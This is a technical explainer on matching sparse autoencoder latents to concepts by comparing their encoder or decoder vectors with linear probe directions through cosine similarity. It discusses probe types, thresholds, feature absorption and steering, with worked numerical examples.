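# Matching sparse autoencoder latents to concepts by cosine similarity with probe directions

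## What is compared: latents, probes and cosine similarity

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part corresponds to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, and a single autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents. Training does not label the latents, so researchers have to find out whether any of them stands for a particular concept, such as "this word starts with S". One common method is to train a separate classifier for the concept on labelled examples, take the direction that the classifier relies on, and measure how closely each latent's vector lines up with it. If one latent lines up closely enough, researchers count the concept as present in the autoencoder's dictionary of latents.

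The test is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) pairs this hypothesis with superposition, the idea that a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. If both ideas are right, single neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts. A classifier trained on labels estimates one concept's direction, while a sparse autoencoder gives many candidate directions without any labels. The test compares the two to see whether they agree.

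The measure of agreement is cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. It is unaffected by their lengths, which is necessary here because the length of a classifier's weight vector depends on things like the units of the activations and the strength of the penalty in training.

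### The autoencoder and its two vectors per latent

At a chosen layer, the language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ typically in the hundreds or thousands. The sparse autoencoder maps $x$ to a longer vector $z$ with one entry per latent, and then maps $z$ back to an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

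Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. A latent fires on an input when its entry is above zero, and the dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an input. The activation function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for its dictionaries. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest values on each input.

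Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $j$, written $e_j$ here, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, $d_j$. With these the equations come apart latent by latent:

$$z_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

The encoder vector helps determine whether the latent fires and how strongly. The decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Both are in the same $d$-dimensional space as $x$, so a researcher can compare either one with a direction found by a classifier.

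Conventions differ slightly between implementations, but this mostly doesn't affect the comparison. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes Gemma Scope, the open dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, as encoding $x$ directly. The TopK code in Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ first. The subtraction only changes the constant added to each latent's input, so $e_j$ keeps its meaning.

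The equations don't require $e_j$ and $d_j$ to be equal, but some early work made them equal by using one matrix for both steps. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post from a team that tied its weights this way, lists this as one of the differences from Anthropic's autoencoder, which had untied weights. Untied weights are now usual, and the two vectors do differ in practice. On the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean cosine of about 0.8 between a latent's own encoder and decoder vectors, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It reports clearly lower values at every depth in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a mean of 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees, for an autoencoder trained on embeddings. In that autoencoder,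 the latents whose two vectors differed most also tended to overlap most with other latents.

### Three ways to get a probe direction

The latents are compared with a linear probe, a classifier fitted to activations labeled positive if the concept is present and negative if it is absent. Fitting the probe gives a vector in activation space, called the probe direction. Three fitting methods are common.

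A logistic probe comes from logistic regression. The model of the data is that the probability of a positive label is $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-s_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a positive example and -1 for a negative one, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. The probe direction is $w$. There is no closed formula for it, so a solver has to search, and the result depends on the solver's settings. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use a fairly typical set: a squared penalty at scikit-learn's default strength, up to 1,000 iterations, and class weights that keep the more numerous label from dominating.

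The difference-in-means probe needs no search. With $\mu_+$ for the mean activation of the positives and $\mu_-$ for that of the negatives, it is

$$m = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and propose it as a simple alternative to logistic regression. The same vector, up to scale, is also a standard tool for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

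Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936, corrects $m$ for the spread of the data:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1} m$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance. To compute it, subtract $\mu_+$ from every positive and $\mu_-$ from every negative, and take the covariance matrix of what remains. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of $m$ that lie along directions in which examples of the same class already vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out a practical obstacle. $\Sigma$ has one row for each dimension of the activation, often several thousand, and with fewer examples than that it has no inverse. They add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting:

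$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} m$$

A very large $\lambda$ outweighs the covariance and leaves $m$ uncorrected, while a small one applies nearly the full correction. The average variance per dimension is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so the same $\lambda$ would have very different effects in the two. They therefore express $\lambda$ as a multiple of that average.

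If the two classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. The difference in means would still generally point in a different direction, because it ignores the covariance.

### The matching procedure

With both sides defined, the test runs as follows.

1. For each concept $c$, run labelled text through the language model and store the activations at the layer on which the autoencoder was trained.
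2. Fit a probe to the stored activations and keep its direction, $p_c$.
3. Choose one vector $v_j$ for every latent (encoder or decoder) and compute $\cos(p_c, v_j)$ for all $j$.
4. Take the latent with the highest value. This is the best match for the concept.
5. Count the concept as present if the best match reaches a match threshold $t$.
6. Report the share of concepts that pass.

For a set of $N$ concepts the final number is

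$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{c : \max_j \cos(p_c, v_j) \ge t\right\}$$

Bal ran the whole sequence on a published autoencoder for GPT-2-small, a small, old language model from OpenAI. He wrote eight positive and eight negative prompts for each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping, cartography and law, and stored the activation at the last token of each prompt. He then compared difference-in-means probes with the autoencoder's decoder vectors. Seven of the 83 concepts (8%) passed. Sixteen prompts per concept are few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, and Bal calls the probe the weakest part of the exercise, so the low share may reflect noisy probes as much as missing latents.

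A small case with three dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. Suppose the positives have mean activation (3, 2, 4) and the negatives (1, 1, 2). The difference-in-means probe is then $m$ = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Let the three decoder vectors be these:

| Latent | Decoder vector | Length | Inner product with m | Cosine with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 11 | 0.73 |
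| 2 | (1, 2, -2) | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (-2, -2, -1) | 3 | -8 | -0.89 |

For latent 1, the sum is 2·0 + 1·3 + 2·4 = 11, and 11 divided by 3·5 is 0.73. Latent 1 is the best match, and the concept passes a threshold of 0.7.

Step 4 runs separately for every concept, so one latent can be the best match for several. In the GPT-2-small run, a single latent was the best match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal decided against a stricter rule that would assign each latent to at most one concept, reasoning that such collisions are worth seeing.

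### Why researchers use it

The main advantage of cosine matching is that it takes little compute. Step 3 uses only the autoencoder's weights, so no data has to pass through the dictionary. Comparing one probe with every latent takes about as many multiplications as encoding a single activation, whereas a method based on how latents fire must encode every labelled example. Bal ranks the cosine match as needing the least compute of four ways to check a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares latents from different autoencoders by decoder cosine instead of by similarity of firing patterns, partly because this also takes less compute. It finds that the two measures track each other well above a cosine of 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. That result concerns pairs of latents and may not hold for a latent and a probe.

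Chanin and colleagues give the same reason for using the test with probes. They trained 26 logistic probes on activations of Gemma-2-2B, one for each possible first letter of a token, and for each letter picked the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. They also tried training a sparse classifier on the activations of all latents and keeping the latent with the largest positive weight. The results were nearly identical, so they chose cosine similarity because it is simpler and takes less compute. First letters are a favourable case, though, because one or two latents stood out far from the rest for most letters, and they remark that any reasonable method would probably have found the same ones.

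The other attraction is that each concept gets one number, and a whole dictionary gets one percentage. Methods based on firing can supply this too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) encodes labelled images, records which latents fire on each image, and scores the overlap with the labels by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts the classes that at least one latent can distinguish from the rest to a given standard. This count has the same form as the share above, with a different score inside the maximum. Any such count can mislead when read alone. At the standard chosen, the autoencoders covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes, but the raw embedding, with no autoencoder, covered 151.

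### What the procedure leaves open

The test requires four choices that its steps don't specify: which vector to compare, which probe to train, whether the sign of the cosine matters, and where to set the threshold. Each choice can change the result in the example.

The cosine depends on whether the latent's encoder or decoder vector is used. If latent 1 has the encoder vector (-2, 3, 6), which is close to its decoder vector (their cosine is 0.94), its cosine with $m$ is 11 divided by 3·7, or 0.52, and the concept no longer passes the 0.7 threshold. Researchers use both versions, sometimes within one paper. For example, Chanin and colleagues select latents by encoder cosine but plot decoder cosines to show how far the selected latent stands out.

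If the within-class variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the other two, with no correlation between axes, linear discriminant analysis divides the first entry of $m$ by 4 and gives the probe direction (0.5, 1, 2). With the same decoder vectors, the cosine for latent 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.96, and the cosine for latent 3 changes from -0.89 to -0.73.

Latent 3 is the worst match for $m$ of the three if the cosine keeps its sign, but the best, at 0.89, if we take the absolute value. Bal uses the absolute value because a direction and its opposite define the same line. But a latent fires only on one side of that line, and adding its decoder vector to an activation pushes the activation only one way. An early version of his code ignored this, and in a test where the matched latent pointed against the concept, it pushed in the wrong direction and measured an effect of exactly zero. His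 matching function now returns the size of the cosine and its sign as separate values, and any later intervention has to be given the sign.

Latent 1 passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.75, and no theorem determines which threshold is right. Bal required 0.9 in a synthetic model with known directions, but only 0.5 in GPT-2-small, where the true directions are unknown and a probe direction has to substitute for them. Chanin and colleagues set no threshold for the best match and then measured how well each selected latent classified tokens. The two projects differ on all four settings. Chanin and colleagues used encoder vectors, logistic probes, signed cosines and no threshold, while Bal used decoder vectors, differences in means, unsigned cosines and a threshold of 0.5.

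## The case for comparing the probe with the decoder vector

The argument for using the decoder vector is that latent $j$ contributes to the reconstruction only along $d_j$. On this view, if a dictionary has a direction for "starts with S", that direction must be one of its decoder vectors, so a researcher looking for it should compare the probe with those. The encoder only computes how much of each decoder vector to use when reconstructing an activation.

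This split between dictionary and coefficients comes from sparse coding, an older method that describes data as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In sparse coding, the dictionary is the main result, and there are several ways to find the coefficients. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also treats activations this way. It writes an activation as a constant plus a sum of unit-length "feature directions", which are the decoder vectors, each with a coefficient of zero or more. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) even calls the decoder columns themselves "latents".

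Some evidence suggests that decoder vectors carry meaning apart from their encoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2-small dictionary. It split the decoder vector of a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. For 1,000 random latents, the team gave a language model descriptions of the components and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The team then replaced the second autoencoder's decoder vectors with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary and trained a new encoder for them. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so a set of decoder vectors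 can remain useful when the encoder changes. This evidence is limited because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the descriptions came from texts that activate the latents, which depends on the encoder.

### Steering with the matched latent

Many researchers look for a concept's latent in order to steer the model, which they do by adding the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, lets the user search for a concept and choose a latent, then returns that latent's decoder vector as the concept vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales the decoder vector to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength $c$ and adds the result at every token of the prompt and response. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) first finds latents that fire across a whole batch of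 example texts, then tries the decoder vector of each. It adds the vector directly instead of replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction, because a reconstruction could introduce its own errors.

For this use, the decoder cosine has a simple interpretation. Suppose a probe gives an activation the score $w \cdot x + b$. Adding $c$ times the unit-length decoder vector changes the score by

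$$c\,\|w\|\cos(w, d_j)$$

Adding a decoder vector whose cosine with the probe direction is 0.5 moves the probe's score half as far as adding a vector of the same length that points exactly along the probe direction. The encoder cosine doesn't measure this effect, because the encoder vector isn't added.

A latent that moves a probe's score may not change what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes two properties of latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Both are based on the tokens that a latent most promotes when its direction passes through the model's output layer. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on generated text. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while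 those with high input scores steered rather poorly, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. A latent with a high decoder cosine could belong to either group.

A researcher also doesn't need decoder cosines to find a latent that can change the output. Chanin and colleagues chose their first-letter latents by encoder cosine and used them to edit the letter that Gemma-2-2B predicted. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength, which subtracts a multiple of one decoder vector and adds a multiple of another. In layers 7 to 9, edits with the best dictionaries replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average, but they worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

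### Evidence from trained dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared latents by decoder cosine partly to save compute and partly because the decoder vector captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. They tested this connection on two dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2-small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They added latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one at a time and measured the reconstruction error after each addition. The error tended to fall when the new latent had a cosine below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary, and to rise when it had a closer counterpart, because the dictionary then added nearly the same thing to the reconstruction twice.

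Individual latents fit this pattern. One pair of latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar tokens. A latent for the phrase "make sure" in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one, where the nearest decoder vectors had cosines of around 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fired, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error was also higher on those inputs, but only by about half as much (2.52 against 2.23).

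The coefficient of 0.87 between decoder cosine and how similarly two latents fire comes from the same two dictionaries. It may not carry over to probes, because a probe direction has no encoder vector, whereas two latents whose decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction probably also have encoder vectors that detect nearly the same thing. A latent can also matter for a concept at a cosine far below 0.5, where the coefficient no longer applies.

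*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) offers a different kind of support. Oursland trained a standard sparse autoencoder on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each encoder vector has one weight per pixel, so he could display it as an image. Most looked like faint noise, and only some had a trace of a digit. His own decoder-free model learned encoder weights that looked like recognisable digits. Oursland concludes that in the standard autoencoder the structure lies in the decoder, since the encoder only has to produce numbers from which the decoder can rebuild the image.

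If this holds for language models, encoder vectors would be a poor place to look for concepts, but the experiment was very different from that setting. The autoencoder had 64 latents for 784 pixels, whereas dictionaries for language models usually have many more latents than dimensions. About half of its latents fired on each image, so it was hardly sparse. Oursland did little tuning and displayed only encoder weights, so his claim about the decoder is an inference. An encoder vector can also look like noise and still separate classes well, because some of its weights may cancel the effect of other patterns in the input.

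### What the inner product with a probe means

The most precise argument for the decoder vector comes from putting the reconstruction through the probe. Let the probe's score be $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Substituting the reconstruction for $x$ gives

$$s(\hat{x}) = w \cdot \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i\Big) + b = (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b) + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The first bracket is the same for every input. The rest is a sum over latents, where latent $i$ adds $w \cdot d_i$ to the score for each unit of its activation $z_i$. For a logistic probe, the score is the log of the odds that the concept is present, so a latent that adds 1 to the score multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The formula holds exactly for any linear probe, and the encoder vectors affect it only through the activations.

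Writing the inner product in terms of the cosine shows what the matching test measures:

$$z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) = \|w\|\; z_i\,\|d_i\|\,\cos(w, d_i)$$

If every decoder vector has length 1, as is conventional, ranking latents by decoder cosine is the same as ranking them by what they add to the score per unit of firing, because the length of $w$ is the same for all latents. Without that convention, the two rankings can differ. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $z_i$ doubles $w \cdot d_i$ but leaves the reconstruction and the cosine unchanged. The convention also matters in training, where many autoencoders have a penalty on their total firing strength. Without a limit on length, training could lower this penalty simply by making the decoder vectors longer and the firing strengths smaller.

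The sum describes the reconstruction, and the original activation differs from it by an error:

$$s(x) = s(\hat{x}) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The last term is large if the dictionary fails to reconstruct the part of the activation the probe relies on. A researcher who looks only at decoder vectors would not see this.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, use these inner products to explain a classifier. They trained a linear probe for blonde hair on celebrity photographs represented by CLIP, a model that places images and text in one embedding space. They then multiplied the probe by the normalised decoder matrix, which gives $w \cdot d_i$ for every latent, and named each decoder vector after the closest word or phrase in CLIP. With a dictionary trained on both images and text, the largest values went to vectors whose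 names concerned blonde hair and women, which matches a known correlation in the photographs. A standard dictionary gave much less relevant names. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to the naming step, which needs decoder vectors that work for both images and text. They describe the values as each concept's contribution to the prediction, but by the formula above they are contributions per unit of firing. A latent with a large value that hardly ever fires on photographs of faces has little effect on how the classifier sorts them.

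The decoder also maps latents back to activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trains probes on the sparse vector $z$ instead of on $x$, then multiplies their weights by the decoder matrix to get a direction in activation space. If a probe puts all its weight on one latent, this direction is that latent's decoder vector. The paper treats the result only as a direction. Because the encoder is non-linear, the probe's intercept has no clean equivalent in activation space, and the translated vector is not the same classifier.

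The decomposition explains what $w \cdot d_i$ means, but it doesn't imply that a concept's latent has the highest decoder cosine, or a cosine near 1. In the three-dimensional example, the difference in means was (2, 1, 2), and linear discriminant analysis turned it into (0.5, 1, 2). A latent whose decoder vector pointed exactly along the difference in means would have a cosine of only 0.87 with the corrected probe. The correction that makes the probe better at telling the classes apart also turns it away from the difference in means.

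### Latents 6510 and 1085

Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for which the cosine alone would mislead. Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B (about 16,000 latents, L0 of 59) is the clear match for "starts with S". It classifies these tokens with an F1 of 0.81, and its decoder vector stands out from the rest in cosine similarity with the logistic probe. Yet it doesn't fire on the token "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can name its first letter.

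Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT". Its decoder cosine with the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. In a ranking by cosine it would look like a minor latent, and any ordinary match threshold would exclude it. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires (presumably on other S words, since 6510 does not fire on this one). Setting the usual strength of latent 6510 to 1 gives the following rough comparison:

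| Latent | Fires on | Decoder cosine | Relative firing strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6510 | most tokens starting with S | about 0.6 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| 1085 | "short" and variants | 0.12 | about 5 | about 0.6 |

The two latents therefore add a similar amount of the probe direction, each on its own tokens.

To test whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time, setting each latent's firing strength to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. They measured how much this changed the score for the correct letter relative to the average score for the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

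That result alone doesn't show which part of the decoder vector matters, since latent 1085 presumably also carries information about the meaning of "short". So they removed the part of the vector that lies along the probe direction:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1. When they repeated the ablation with $d'$ in place of $d$, the latent no longer had a significant effect. A cosine of 0.12 means that the removed part accounts for only 0.12², or 1.4%, of the vector's squared length. The remaining 98.6% had almost no influence on this task.

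This is strong evidence that the probe found a direction the model uses, and that latent 1085 supplies it for this token. The latent's cosine with the probe is also fairly typical, since most of the latents that Chanin and colleagues found taking over a first letter in this way had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15.

They call the effect absorption, and a model with two features shows how the contribution moves from one latent to another. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", as unit vectors at right angles. Every input with $f_2$ also has $f_1$. With a parameter $\delta$ between 0 and 1, suppose the autoencoder has these vectors:

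$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On the word "short", the activation is $f_1 + f_2$. With ReLU and no biases, latent 1 fires at $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 fires at 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the probe is $f_1$, latent 1 adds $1 - \delta$ to the score and latent 2 adds $\delta$, so the total is always 1. The total firing strength, $2 - \delta$, falls as $\delta$ grows, so a penalty on firing pushes the autoencoder towards $\delta = 1$, where latent 1 doesn't fire on "short" and latent 2 provides the whole score.

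The decoder cosine between the probe and latent 1 is 1 throughout, which is what a supporter of decoder matching would want from a guide to the concept's direction. But the cosine doesn't show whether the latent detects the concept, because it remains 1 even when the latent stops firing on an entire word. A latent can even match a probe well and never fire, in which case it adds nothing to any score.

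A measure of contribution has to include the firing strength, and Chanin and colleagues describe one in an appendix. For a given input, they divide what a latent adds along the probe direction by the activation's own projection on it:

$$\frac{z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

A latent whose share exceeds a chosen level counts as carrying the concept for that input, and several latents can reach that level together. This measure takes less compute than ablation and works at any layer. Ablating a latent on the word itself tells researchers little after about layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it makes its prediction. The researchers still used ablation for their main results because a projection shows only that the direction is present in the reconstruction. The ratio is also less reliable when $x \cdot p$ is close to zero, because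 a small contribution can then look like a very large share.

### Several decoder vectors together

If a dictionary spreads a concept over several latents, a few decoder vectors together might rebuild the concept's direction even if none does so alone. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. Their concept vectors were differences in mean activation between two classes of image, and they searched for a weighted sum of decoder vectors with a high cosine to the target and few non-zero weights. Fewer than 100 of the roughly 32,000 decoder vectors were enough for a good approximation, while random targets were much harder to rebuild. Sums of only 20 steered the model about as well as the original vectors. The ordinary matching test considers one decoder vector at a time, so it can miss a direction that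 several express together. For example, if 20 decoder vectors at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 0.2 with a concept, their best combination has a cosine of 0.89. However, Rajaram and colleagues allowed negative weights, which went to latents that fire on the class being subtracted. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's reconstructions use only non-negative amounts of each decoder vector, so it can't produce such a sum itself. The weights could instead come from running the concept vector through the encoder, but *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that the resulting decomposition can be misleading. A good approximation therefore shows that the decoder vectors can express the concept's direction, but not that the autoencoder uses them together that way.

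## The case for choosing the vector by the kind of probe

There are two kinds of probe direction, and a rule that always uses the decoder vector, or always the encoder vector, treats them the same. A reading direction shows whether a concept is present, through its inner product with an activation. A writing direction is the one along which activations move when the concept appears. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis fit a reading direction, while a difference in means estimates a writing direction. A latent's encoder vector reads the activation, and its decoder vector writes to the reconstruction. On this view, a logistic or discriminant probe should be compared with the encoder vector, and a difference-in-means probe with the decoder vector.

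### Filters and patterns in neuroimaging

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that the classifier's weights can be badly wrong as a map of brain activity. In their terms, a filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the sensors, and a pattern is how strongly that signal appears at each sensor.

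In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, -1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second sensor. Someone who read the filter weights as signal strengths would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal equally strongly.

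In another example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (-1.5, 0), so again only the first sensor carries information about the class. The noise at the two sensors is correlated, and linear discriminant analysis uses the second sensor to cancel some of it. Its weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the second sensor gets twice the weight of the first. The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone, but the cosine between the weights and the difference in means is only 0.45.

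Haufe and colleagues explain this by noting that a filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern is the best direction for amplifying the signal, but suppressing the rest moves the filter away from the pattern, towards directions at right angles to the strongest noise.

They measured the effect in 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and one distractor made up 60%. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on the weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76. After a conversion described below, the same classifiers gave patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. A correlation between two vectors is their cosine after subtracting each one's mean, so a mismatched cosine could be lower by a similar amount when a distractor dominates.

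Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. They added time stamps or extra brightness to medical images, and changed the defining body part in synthetic pictures of birds. They treated the resulting change in a network's activations as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the difference in means had a higher cosine similarity with this direction than did the weights of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. The support vector machine separated the classes better. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adopted the pattern version because classifier weights tend to pick up distractors.

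The result partly follows from using a change in activations as the reference. A difference in means is the same kind of object, so it had an advantage. The experiment shows that classifier weights are a poor estimate of how a concept changes activations, but they can still be the better way to detect the concept.

### Two overlapping features

A two-dimensional case shows what this means for a sparse autoencoder. Suppose every activation is

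$$x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2, \qquad v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6.

When feature 1 is absent, the activation is (0, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), with a mean of (0.3, 0.4). When it is present, the activation is (1, 0) or (1.6, 0.8), with a mean of (1.3, 0.4). The difference in means is (1, 0), which is $v_1$. Feature 2 cancels out because it is equally common in both classes.

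The two positive activations lie on one line parallel to $v_2$ and the two negative ones lie on another, so the widest-margin separator points at right angles to $v_2$, along the unit vector $w$ = (0.8, -0.6). Scoring with $w$ gives both positives 0.8 and both negatives 0. Scoring with $v_1$ gives the positives 1 and 1.6 and the negatives 0 and 0.6, so the gap is half as wide.

Now take an autoencoder that recovers both features perfectly. Its decoder vectors are $v_1$ and $v_2$. The encoder vector of latent 1 has to return $f_1$ whatever the value of $f_2$, so it must be a multiple of $w$, namely (1, -0.75). The cosines for this latent are:

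| | Difference in means (1, 0) | Separator (0.8, -0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Encoder vector (1, -0.75) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The latent is perfect, but the two mismatched comparisons give it only 0.8. For a general overlap $r = v_1 \cdot v_2$, the separator points along $v_1 - r v_2$. This vector has length $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ and an inner product of $1 - r^2$ with $v_1$, so

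$$\cos(w, v_1) = \frac{1 - r^2}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

At an overlap of 0.9, the mismatched cosine is 0.44. This is below Bal's threshold of 0.5 for GPT-2-small, so the concept would count as absent even though the dictionary represents it perfectly.

Matching by kind also has a drawback, because it gives high scores to neighbouring latents. At the same overlap, the difference in means has a cosine of 1 with the right decoder vector and 0.9 with the wrong one. If the dictionary had no latent for feature 1, the concept would still pass most thresholds because of its cosine with latent 2. The separator's cosines with the two decoder vectors are 0.44 and 0, so it identifies the right latent more clearly despite the lower score. In this example, a mismatch between probe and vector affects thresholding more than ranking.

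Some interpretability researchers have claimed in online discussions that the best vector for probing a concept isn't the best one for steering. In the example, adding $v_1$ to an activation raises $f_1$ by 1 and doesn't change $f_2$. Adding the separator raises $f_1$ by 1.25 and lowers $f_2$ by 0.75, because (0.8, -0.6) equals $1.25\,v_1 - 0.75\,v_2$. One contributor instead proposed probing with the feature's own vector and, to avoid side effects, steering with a vector orthogonal to those of all the other features. That makes sense if later layers measure feature 2 by an inner product with $v_2$, since adding $v_1$ would then raise the measured value by 0.6. So which vector steers with fewer side effects depends on how later layers compute the features from the activation.

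### Converting a probe with the covariance

A researcher who has a logistic probe and wants to compare it with decoder vectors can convert it first. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that the pattern accounts for all the variation linked to the filter's output. For a single filter $w$ and data covariance $\Sigma_x$, it is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \text{Cov}(x,\, w \cdot x)$$

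Each entry of the pattern is thus the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. In the two-feature example,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is $v_1$ again, up to scale. The covariance is a sum with one term per feature, and the term for feature 2 is zero because $w$ is orthogonal to $v_2$.

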